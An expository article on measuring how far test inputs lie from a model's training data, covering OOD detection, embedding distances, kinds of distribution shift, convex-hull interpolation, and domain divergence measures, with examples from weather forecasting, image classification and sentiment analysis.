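# Measuring how far a test situation lies from a model's training data

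## What "far from the training data" means and how a measure of it is tested

Machine-learning models learn from a limited set of examples, and people then use them on inputs that may not resemble those examples. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn, and an input from any other distribution is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). For example, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) notes that datasets for self-driving cars typically contain common urban objects such as cars and pedestrians, so a kangaroo on the road may be an OOD object.

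OOD is a yes-or-no label, so it doesn't show how far the kangaroo lies from anything in the training data, or whether a deer would lie closer. A *distance measure* is any number meant to quantify how far away an input lies, whether or not it is a metric in the mathematical sense. Engineers want one because, if errors grow with distance, it could warn them before the errors occur. Whether a given measure can do this has to be tested.

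### An example from weather forecasting

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the global atmosphere, on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on the full record. For a second, they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger cyclones have lower pressure, so this roughly amounts to removing all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. For two more versions, they removed only the samples in which pressure fell that low in one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They then tested the versions on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023.

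One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour within a day in 2023. Almost all of the full version's forecasts had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, the level of a Category 5 storm. Every forecast from the version without strong tropical cyclones had Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. The versions without strong cyclones in one basin did much better on that basin's storms. They forecast intensification for all of them, and the version without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 storms there.

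The label "out-of-distribution" doesn't measure how far a test situation lies from the training data. A Category 5 cyclone in the Western Pacific is out-of-distribution both for a model trained without any strong tropical cyclones and for a model trained on them only in other oceans. It is evidently much farther from the first model's training data.

It is not obvious which number would measure how far a storm lies from the training data. Pressure alone is not enough. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many low-pressure storms from the middle latitudes, so Hurricane Lee's pressure was well within the range of the data. But those storms arise from different physics, and low pressure goes with high wind much less reliably in them, which is probably why they didn't help the model.

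The size of the step can also depend on which output is being predicted. The version of FourCastNet that failed on intensity predicted the storms' tracks about as well as the full version did. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference between track and intensity in newer models that produce many forecasts at once. For about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025, the model FGN assigned more probability to the observed positions than the leading physics-based ensemble did, but it still tended to underestimate peak winds. Some of that underestimate may arise because the training data understate cyclone winds, rather than because the storms lie far from the training data.

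### Single items and whole distributions

Photographs and sentences don't come with a numerical scale the way pressure does, so researchers usually measure the distance between their *embeddings*. An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an input, treated as a point in space. If the network has learned useful features, inputs with similar content should be close together.

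An *item-level distance* places a single test item relative to the training data: this photograph, this question. A *divergence* compares two whole distributions and returns one number for the pair. The Hellinger distance, which *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) applies to changes in how often each class occurs, is a compact example. For class probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

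$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\lVert\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\rVert_2 ,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If two classes each make up half of the training data and the split in use becomes 90 to 10, the value is about 0.32. The two kinds of number can disagree, since a test set may have a small divergence from the training data overall and still contain a few items that lie very far out.

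Both kinds depend on the embedding. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sorts image datasets into near, middle and far groups using four distances in the embedding space of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space. Under three of the distances, the order of the datasets was nearly the same across three sizes of CLIP. The fourth, which compared images with the names of the training classes, gave an order that changed with model size. A dataset of house numbers fell in the middle group relative to one training set and in the far group relative to another. A test set's distance therefore depends on the training set as well as the embedding.

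### Changes in the inputs and changes in the correct answer

The joint distribution of an input $x$ and its correct answer $y$ factors as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for a given input stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of animals is tested on cartoons of the same animals. Under *concept shift*, the correct answer for a given input changes. Under *label shift*, some classes become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Under *semantic shift*, the test data includes classes that were absent from training.

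No distance computed on inputs can detect concept shift. In the strict form given in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), the class probabilities for a given input change while the input distribution stays the same. Every divergence between the old and new input distributions is therefore zero, but the model may still fail badly.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) examines a realistic case in which both the inputs and the answers may change. A model trained on West Virginia data to predict employment from demographics is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds the model already often got wrong, or more people of kinds that are rare in West Virginia. Both are changes in the inputs. The answers may also differ, because people with the same demographics may be more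 likely to have a job in one state than in the other. To separate these causes, the method trains a classifier to tell the two states apart, gives the most weight to people whom the classifier cannot confidently assign to either state, and compares the model's error on such people in each state. Any gap that remains comes from a change in the answers. The comparison requires labelled data from Maryland, and people who turn to a distance measure usually don't have labelled data from the new setting.

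*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be determined from labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs only if these, together with assumptions about the shift, uniquely determine $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, in the new data. An invented medical test shows why. Half the patients in the training data are sick. The test reads high for 80% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, so a classifier that labels patients with high readings "sick" and the rest "healthy" is right 70% of the time. In a new clinic, 72% of readings are high, compared with 60% in the training data. If more patients there are sick and the test behaves as before (label shift), 80% of them must be sick, and accuracy rises to 76%. If each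 reading instead carries the same probability of sickness as before (covariate shift), accuracy falls to 69%. The new readings have the same distribution in both cases, so any measure of its distance from the training distribution gives the same value, even though accuracy rises in one case and falls in the other.

Anyone who predicts errors from a distance computed on inputs therefore assumes, often without saying so, that the correct answer for a given input stays the same. The example also shows that a shift does not always do harm. Some shifts lower a model's loss, so *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) gives signed values to the shifts it analyses.

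### Three formulas

*Cosine distance* compares the directions of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ and ignores their lengths:

$$d_{\cos}(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

It is 0 when the two point the same way, 1 when they stand at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

The *k-nearest-neighbour distance* of a test item $x$ is its average distance to the $k$ closest training items $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(k)}$, for any underlying distance $d$:

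$$d_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big(x,x_{(i)}\big).$$

With $k=1$, the $k$-nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest training item. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this form with cosine distance in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They compare deciding whether an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) to deciding how many grains can be taken from a heap before it stops being a heap. An African bush elephant may count as OOD merely because the training label reads "African elephant". They therefore measure the degree of shift. They split each CLIP embedding into one half for content and one for style, take the nearest-neighbour distance in each half, and sort images into eight levels of distance for each.

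*Mahalanobis distance* takes account of the shape of the training data. With mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together), it is

$$d_M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)} .$$

For a classifier, researchers commonly compute it from the mean of each class and keep the smallest value.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the shape of the training data can matter. The data have mean $(0,0)$, a variance of 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.9 between the coordinates, so they form a narrow diagonal cloud. The example compares the points $A=(2,2)$ and $B=(1,-1)$.

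| Point | Euclidean distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 2) | √8 ≈ 2.83 | √(8/1.9) ≈ 2.05 |
| B = (1, −1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √(2/0.1) ≈ 4.47 |

By straight-line distance, $A$ is twice as far out as $B$. Mahalanobis distance reverses the order because the data vary much more along the direction of $A$ (variance 1.9) than along the direction of $B$ (variance 0.1). Neither coordinate of $B$ is unusual by itself, but the combination is, as strong wind without low pressure would be in a tropical cyclone.

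Nearest-neighbour distance could give yet another answer. If the training set included one stray item at $(1,-1.1)$, $B$ would lie only 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, and we would need a larger $k$ to see how isolated $B$ is.

### Detection, accuracy and single answers

The same scores serve three different tasks, and success at one does not carry over to the others.

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames it as a hypothesis test on a single sample, which computes a score and rejects the hypothesis that the sample came from the training distribution if the score falls past a threshold. Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the ROC curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets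 a score more indicative of being OOD than a randomly chosen input from the training distribution does. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Distance in a classifier's embedding can fail to identify out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs when training did not require the features that distinguish them from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537. The network could classify its training images without features that tell dogs from cats, so its embedding placed dogs among the cats. Li and colleagues argue that distance in a network's features, coming from another distribution, and the model's uncertainty about its answer are three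 different properties. Their argument matters most for OOD inputs that resemble familiar ones. On the graded images of Long and colleagues, most detectors gained nearly 40% in AUC between the smallest and the largest change in content.

*Accuracy prediction* concerns a whole test set without labels. The aim is to estimate what share of it a model will get right, or at least to rank models or test sets correctly. The usual yardstick for a ranking is Spearman's correlation, which compares two orderings and runs from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reversed order). For $n$ cases without ties, with $r_i$ the difference between the two ranks of case $i$, it is

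$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) prefer rank correlation to a straight-line fit because a few outliers can make the fit look strong even when the ordering is poor.

*Error prediction* means judging whether a particular answer is wrong. A method can estimate accuracy correctly and still fail at this. If a classifier gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, a method that marks 20 of the correct answers as errors will estimate the accuracy at exactly 80% without finding a single mistake. Detecting inputs far from the training data does not reliably identify errors either, because a model may label a cartoon cat correctly and mislabel a blurred photo of an ordinary one.

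### Four tests of a measure

A measure is *predictive* if researchers fix it before they see the tested model's results and it then forecasts where the model fails. It is *descriptive* if they compute or tune it from the failures it is supposed to explain. Li and colleagues show how much tuning can matter. When they kept only the embedding directions that best separated a known OOD dataset from the training data, the AUC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. Only someone who already has the OOD data can get this gain. In the extreme case, the definition of distance includes failure itself, so the forecast is always correct.

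Some measures avoid circularity because they don't use any model's errors, but they can be calculated only after the weather has occurred. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) measured how far later weather exceeded the 1979 to 2017 record for each location and calendar month. At a lead time of two days, the errors of three AI models grew almost linearly with that margin, while those of a physics-based model grew much less. Choosing test cases by their outcome can favour a model that predicts extremes too often, so the researchers repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record. The physics-based model still performed better.

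A measure that works on one model or dataset may not work on another. Li and colleagues found that the directions that helped detect one out-of-distribution dataset made detection worse on others. Garg and colleagues raise the same concern about methods that fit a line from distance to accuracy on a few labelled test sets, because the line can change with the kind of shift. In the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, nine of ten methods for predicting accuracy reached a rank correlation above 0.7 on small images with artificial corruptions such as noise, but none did on wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

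One test of a distance measure is whether it predicts accuracy on new data better than a model's accuracy on familiar data does. If models that do well on familiar images also tend to do well on new ones, any score that tracks a model's general quality will correlate with its accuracy on the new images, even if the score has nothing to do with distance. Yu and colleagues tested 1,444 models on 29 datasets, but their ten methods don't include familiar-data accuracy. Two of the ten scored above 0.99 on ImageNet-V2, a test set whose makers imitated the original data collection as closely as they could. Familiar-data accuracy might well do nearly as well there.

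A correlation between distance and error does not show that distance causes the error, because distant items may also be harder, rarer or worse in quality. The direct test is to change the training data and keep the test items the same. The FourCastNet experiment did this by removing strong cyclones from the training data. As a control, another version was trained with the same number of samples removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept. It forecast Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on the full data, so the smaller quantity of data cannot explain why the version trained without strong cyclones failed.

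The versions trained without strong cyclones in one basin performed somewhat worse than the full version, and Sun and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had fewer intense storms to learn from. The random control cannot rule that out, because it kept every strong storm. To separate the effect of distance from the effect of having fewer strong storms, one would have to remove an equal number of them from the other basins and see whether the forecasts worsened as much.

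## Whether a test point lies inside the training data's convex hull

A simple way to decide whether an input lies beyond the training data is to draw a boundary around the data and see which side the input falls on. The usual boundary is the *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains every training point. In two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins in a board. For training points $x_1,\dots,x_N$ it consists of all their weighted averages:

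$$\operatorname{conv}(X)=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i x_i \;:\; \alpha_i\ge 0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i=1\Big\}.$$

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define a model as *interpolating* on an input that lies inside the hull or on its edge, and *extrapolating* on any other input. Many people expect neural networks to do well when they interpolate and badly when they extrapolate, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls a folk theory. Engineers have acted on this expectation by trusting a neural network only within the hull of its training data, a practice that *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces back to 1994. The "Novelty Horizon", a 2026 proposal, also uses a hull condition. If the expectation were right, we could predict a model's failures from hull membership,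 without any labels from the new setting.

### How many examples it takes to surround a new one

A point lies outside the hull if, in at least one direction, it lies farther out than every training point. For photographs, a direction is a weighted sum of pixel values. With more dimensions, a new point has more directions in which it can lie farther out than every training point, so the number of training points needed to surround it grows very fast.

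Balestriero and colleagues state a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if $N$ is below it. For 100 dimensions the threshold is $2^{50}/100$, or about 11 trillion points. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about a million training images, each with far more than 100 dimensions.

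The true threshold is much higher than the one Balestriero and colleagues give. The 1988 result they cite for their theorem concerns how many points one can draw before any of them falls inside the hull of the others, which is roughly $2^{d/2}$. If only about one point in $N$ is inside at that stage, a new point has only about a 1-in-$N$ chance of being inside. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the number of points needed for the hull to contain most new points. For points drawn from a ball, this threshold is about $d^{d/2}$, as Pivovarov proved, or $10^{100}$ in 100 dimensions. For a cube, which is a better model of pixel values with a fixed minimum and maximum, it is about $2.139^d$, or $10^{33}$. These formulas hold in the limit of many dimensions, so the figures for 100 are rough. The correction strengthens the conclusion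 of Balestriero and colleagues, since ImageNet falls short of even their lower threshold by a factor of about ten million.

### Test images and the hull of the training images

Photographs don't fill a ball or a cube evenly, and may lie close to a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. This doesn't make interpolation easier, because the hull contains only straight-line mixtures of the training points. For example, if two training points are at the ends of a quarter circle, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, their hull is the straight segment joining them. The point halfway along the arc, about $(0.71, 0.71)$, is outside that hull.

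Balestriero and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. The number of points needed rose exponentially with $d$ even when they drew the points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through $d$ dimensions. When they used a flat four-dimensional space inside a larger one, the extra dimensions made no difference. The number of points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data.

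They then used images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. They took a patch from the centre of each image, expanded it in steps to cover more of the image, and counted how many test patches lay inside the hull of the training patches at each size. The share fell exponentially as the number of pixel values grew, and became negligible well before the patch covered the whole image.

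A trained network represents images by more useful features than pixels, so test images might fall inside the convex hull of the training images when both are represented by those features. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet18, an image classifier that represents each image by 512 numbers. They trained it on ImageNet, picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers at random, and checked hull membership using only those numbers. For comparison, they repeated the selection and check on 512 numbers computed from the pixels by a random linear mapping.

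| Test images | Representation | Inside, 10 coordinates | Inside, 20 coordinates | Inside, 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random mapping | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | trained ResNet18 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | random mapping | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR | trained ResNet18 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | random mapping | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet | trained ResNet18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |

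Dropping coordinates can move a point into the hull but never out of it. The CIFAR and ImageNet images that lie outside in 30 of ResNet18's coordinates therefore also lie outside in all 512. On both datasets, fewer test images lay inside the hull at 20 and 30 coordinates with the trained network than with the random mapping.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had already found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull of the training images, and had measured how far outside. The distance from a test image $x$ to the hull is the distance to the closest weighted average of training images:

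$$d_{\text{hull}}(x)=\min_{\alpha}\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i}\alpha_i x_i\Big\rVert_2 ,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1 .$$

In CIFAR-10, the farthest test image lies about 3,500 from the hull, in units of pixel intensity. Yousefzadeh compares this with the hull's diameter, 13,621, and calls the extrapolation moderate. But the diameter makes the distance look small because it is set by the two training images farthest apart, which are almost as different as a completely black image and a completely white one (about 14,100, the maximum for images of this size). The farthest test image's distance from the hull is about 72% of the average distance between two training images, 4,838. All the test images also lay outside the hull in the features of a network trained on CIFAR-10, even in a layer with only 64 dimensions.

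Networks classify most of these test images correctly. A classifier can do this without surrounding examples if its boundaries between classes continue in the right places for a moderate distance beyond the hull. Yousefzadeh distinguishes this kind of extrapolation from leaving the subject matter of the training data altogether, such as asking a classifier of shoes about tumours in a liver scan, but both count as outside the hull. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) likewise cautions against treating everything outside the hull as out-of-distribution. Ordinary test sets are meant to come from the training distribution, yet almost all the test images in these collections lie outside the hull. Since this is true both of images the model gets right and of those it gets wrong, hull membership cannot predict errors.

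### Fewer dimensions, and distance instead of membership

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts that the hull contains almost no test points in high dimensions but argues that the high-dimensional space is the wrong one to check. On the quarter circle, the natural coordinate is the angle, and 45° lies between 0° and 90°. The units in a network's last hidden layer may likewise all respond to a few underlying quantities.

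To recover those quantities, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in the last hidden layer. An *autoencoder*, a network that passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it, learned to reproduce the activity of those 128 units from 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. When the reconstruction replaced the real activity, the classifier kept its accuracy with eight numbers, and in some cases with four. Almost all test images lay inside the hull of the training images in the compressed spaces of up to eight dimensions, but not in the 128-unit layer itself.

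Much of this follows from the small number of dimensions alone. When Balestriero and colleagues looked at only ten coordinates, even a random mapping put 81% to 89% of the test images inside the hull. The more informative result is that the classifier stays accurate with so few dimensions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* concludes that both sides are probably right, because most predictions are close to interpolation along the manifold but extrapolation with respect to the hull. The same test image can therefore count as interpolation or extrapolation for the same model, depending on the space one chooses.

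Hull membership is a yes-or-no label, like "out-of-distribution", and some researchers have loosened it. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* describes an enlarged hull for high-dimensional problems in which the ordinary hull may exclude too much. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a graded quantity computed from the network's features.

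Bonnasse-Gahot compared hull membership with distance as predictors of whether a classifier labels an image correctly. In the 16-dimensional compressed space, about half of the test images lay inside the hull, which left enough images inside and outside to compare. A logistic regression predicted whether the classifier got an image right from whether the image lay inside the hull and how far it was from the nearest training image. Distance was the stronger predictor. An image far from any training image was more likely to be misclassified even if it lay inside the hull, and an image just outside the hull but close to a training image was usually classified correctly. The effect of membership was unreliable across the networks and datasets.

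The result for distance held for most combinations of dataset, network and distance formula. The exception was a simple type of network that performed poorly on CIFAR-10, where some of the distances did not follow the pattern. One of the three formulas measures the distance to the nearest training image of the correct class, so it requires the test image's label. The other two, straight-line and cosine distance, do not, and could be used for prediction. But the regression does not include the classifier's confidence. Because the classifier computes its answer directly from the last hidden layer, distance in that layer may carry the same information as its confidence.

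### When a distant question already has an answer

These test images came from the same collections as the training images. Farther from the training data, distance can be misleading in another way, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, show with an artificial example. They chose the function

$$f(x,y)=\sin(x^2+y^2).$$

The function's value depends only on $u=x^2+y^2$, the square of the distance $r$ from the origin, and it repeats each time $u$ increases by $2\pi$, or about 6.28. The 1,200 training points came from a quarter of a ring with radii from 1 to 2.2, where $u$ runs from 1 to 4.84. The test points came from the same quarter at radii from 2.2 to 4, where $u$ runs from 4.84 to 16. All the test points lie outside the hull of the training points, so hull membership does not distinguish between them.

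Suppose we know that the function repeats. A query with $u=9$ must have the same answer as a point with $u=9-6.28=2.72$, which the training data cover. A query with $u=6$ has no such counterpart. The queries therefore fall into alternating bands:

| Radius of the query | Range of $u$ | Do the training data and the period fix the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 to 2.70 | 4.84 to 7.28 | no |
| 2.70 to 3.34 | 7.28 to 11.12 | yes |
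| 3.34 to 3.68 | 11.12 to 13.57 | no |
| 3.68 to 4.00 | 13.57 to 16.00 | yes |

The bands with fixed answers contain 56.3% of the queries. These queries lie an average of 1.16 from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the others. Using nearness to pick out the answerable queries would be worse than guessing, and Rocha and colleagues report an AUC of 0.69 in the wrong direction. A detector based on nearest-neighbour distance abstained on both groups, including the queries with fixed answers.

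Because temperatures follow the seasons, someone with daily temperatures from January to July can predict next March better than the coming October, even though October is closer in time. Whether the data determine an answer depends partly on the rule that connects inputs to answers, which a distance computed from inputs alone cannot reflect.

The training points don't show that the function repeats. They cover only 0.61 of one period, and a function that followed the sine curve up to $u=4.84$ and then levelled off would fit them equally well. Rocha and colleagues obtained the period from a computer search through short formulas built from a fixed list of operations. The list included the sine, and the search recovered the exact function. When they removed the sine, the search returned a wrong formula, although its poor fit to the training data revealed the error. The recovered formula is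 also correct for the 43.7% of queries that they count as undetermined. They count these queries as undetermined because they use only the formula's period and its range from −1 to 1 to decide which answers are fixed. Someone who trusted the whole formula would regard every query as answerable.

The gap in distance also depends on how far out the queries extend. If they had stopped at a radius of 3.68, the average distances to the edge of the training region would have been about 0.83 and 0.79, so distance would have been almost useless for finding the answerable queries, but hardly misleading.

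The detector's warning was correct for a neural network. Rocha and colleagues trained six networks on the same points, and the group's error was 4.43 on the queries whose answers the data determined and 4.21 on the others, for a function whose values stay between −1 and 1. Anyone relying on those networks should have abstained on all the queries, as the detector did. The example refutes the idea that data can never determine the answer to a distant query, but it gives no reason to stop using distance to forecast a network's errors. A single constructed function also can't show how often data determine the answers to distant queries in practice, where data are noisy and the rule may have no short formula (nobody has one for photographs).

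A second experiment by Rocha and colleagues does bear on predicting a model's errors. They trained networks to learn $1/r^2$, building them to compute $r$ exactly and ignore a point's angle. The error was 0.046 at angles absent from training, close to the 0.049 on familiar points, but 4.88 at radii absent from training. Distance in the plane depends on both angle and radius, although only a new radius can make these networks fail.

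## Divergence between text domains and between languages

A sentiment classifier decides whether a review is positive or negative. In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) trained one on each of five kinds of review and tested each classifier on all five. The classifier trained on book reviews had an F-score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.92 on other book reviews, 0.87 on camera reviews and 0.79 on film reviews. Researchers call each kind of text a *domain*. They train a classifier on examples from the *source* domain, and people then use it in the *target* domain.

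Computing a divergence requires only unlabelled reviews, which are usually easy to collect from a new domain. The divergence could therefore show in advance that a model trained on book reviews will lose more accuracy on film reviews than on camera reviews.

### An upper limit on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a domain it was not trained on. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that the training method can choose from, such as all linear classifiers on word counts. For any classifier $h$ in $H$, with error rate $\varepsilon_S(h)$ in the source domain and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ in the target domain,

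$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda .$$

If the divergence comes from finite samples, the right-hand side has one more term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ can be measured on labelled source reviews. The divergence is

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big| .$$

To compute it, take two classifiers from $H$ and count how often they disagree in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair produces. Counting disagreements doesn't require labels. The last term is the combined error of the single classifier $h^*$ that does best on both domains together:

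$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)\big].$$

The proof combines three inequalities. In the target domain, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most their disagreement rate in the source domain plus half the divergence. In the source domain, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates.

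Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without target labels, because it includes the error of $h^*$ in the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treated $\lambda$ as negligible for product reviews, reasoning that a classifier with positive weights on positive words and negative weights on negative words should work for any product.

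*Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) notes that people express sentiment differently in different domains. For example, "predictable" may be praise for an oven and a complaint about a novel. A classifier that gives the word a single weight will make mistakes in one of the two domains, even if the word is equally common in both. These mistakes come from concept shift, which raises $\lambda$ but need not affect the divergence.

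### Training a classifier to tell the domains apart

Computing the divergence in the bound exactly is impractical even for linear classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues therefore used a simpler quantity, now usually called the *proxy A-distance*. One takes equal numbers of unlabelled reviews from the two domains, marks each with the domain it came from, and trains a classifier to predict the mark. If this domain classifier has error rate $e$, the distance is

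$$d_A=2(1-2e).$$

At an error of 50%, the domain classifier does no better than chance, and the distance is 0. At an error of 10%, the distance is $2(1-0.2)=1.6$, and a perfect domain classifier gives the maximum of 2. Kashyap and colleagues leave out the factor of 2, so they get 0.8 for an error of 10%. Measuring the error on reviews held out from the domain classifier's training is best, since a large network could memorise its training reviews and make any two samples look completely different.

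The proxy A-distance is a lower estimate of the divergence in the bound, so putting it into the formula doesn't give a guaranteed limit on the error rate. The result doesn't usefully predict the error rate either. Ben-David and colleagues tested it on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target domain. For classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews, the distance term alone was well above 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. Ranking the source domains by distance was more informative, since classifiers trained on more distant domains made more errors on clothing reviews.

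They also used the theory to decide when to discard source data. For a linear classifier on 1,600 words and word pairs, with a total divergence of 0.715, the bound is lowest when using only target data once there are about 3,130 labelled target reviews, however many source reviews are available.

A domain classifier also uses differences that have nothing to do with the task. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a hypothetical network trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. If that pixel is yellow in the test photographs, a domain classifier can separate the training and test sets perfectly, so the distance is at its maximum, though nobody would expect a practical system to fail. Reviews from two websites could differ in the same way if one site added a standard line to the end of every review.

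### Comparing word frequencies

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* needs no trained classifier. It starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two probability distributions,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which has no finite value if $P$ contains a word that never occurs in $Q$. To avoid this, Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

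$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no words in common. Suppose half the words in book reviews are "great" and half are "plot", while half the words in camera reviews are "great" and half are "battery". In the average distribution, "great" has probability 0.5 and the other two words have 0.25 each. Each Kullback-Leibler term is $0.5\log_2 1+0.5\log_2 2=0.5$, so their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is also 0.5. For real text, researchers typically remove very common words such as "the" and use the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. Unlike compound divergence, a measure used with compositional splits, a comparison of word frequencies doesn't take into account how words are combined.

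Kashyap and colleagues compared 12 measures on about 130 pairs of domains. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, for three tasks: marking each word's part of speech, finding names of people and places, and classifying sentiment. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the drop in score from the source domain to the target domain. The table gives six of the 12 measures.

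| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Rényi divergence generalises Kullback-Leibler divergence. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of the two domains' embeddings after a non-linear transformation, and its row shows one of the four versions tested. Vocabulary overlap is the share of the target's words that also occur in the source, so its correlations should be negative.

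The measure that best predicted the drop in performance was different in each of the three tasks. Jensen-Shannon divergence was close to the best in all of them, although it uses only word counts, while the proxy A-distance and maximum mean discrepancy used DistilBERT. Cosine distance between embeddings, which many researchers use, was almost unrelated to the drop in two of the tasks.

The high correlations for sentiment come from only 20 pairs drawn from five domains, and one domain, film reviews, has a large influence on them. The four largest drops all occurred when a classifier trained on a product domain was tested on film reviews. Even a classifier trained on film reviews scored only 0.83 on them, the lowest in-domain score of the five. Any measure that separated film reviews from product reviews would have done well here, even if it could not rank the product domains.

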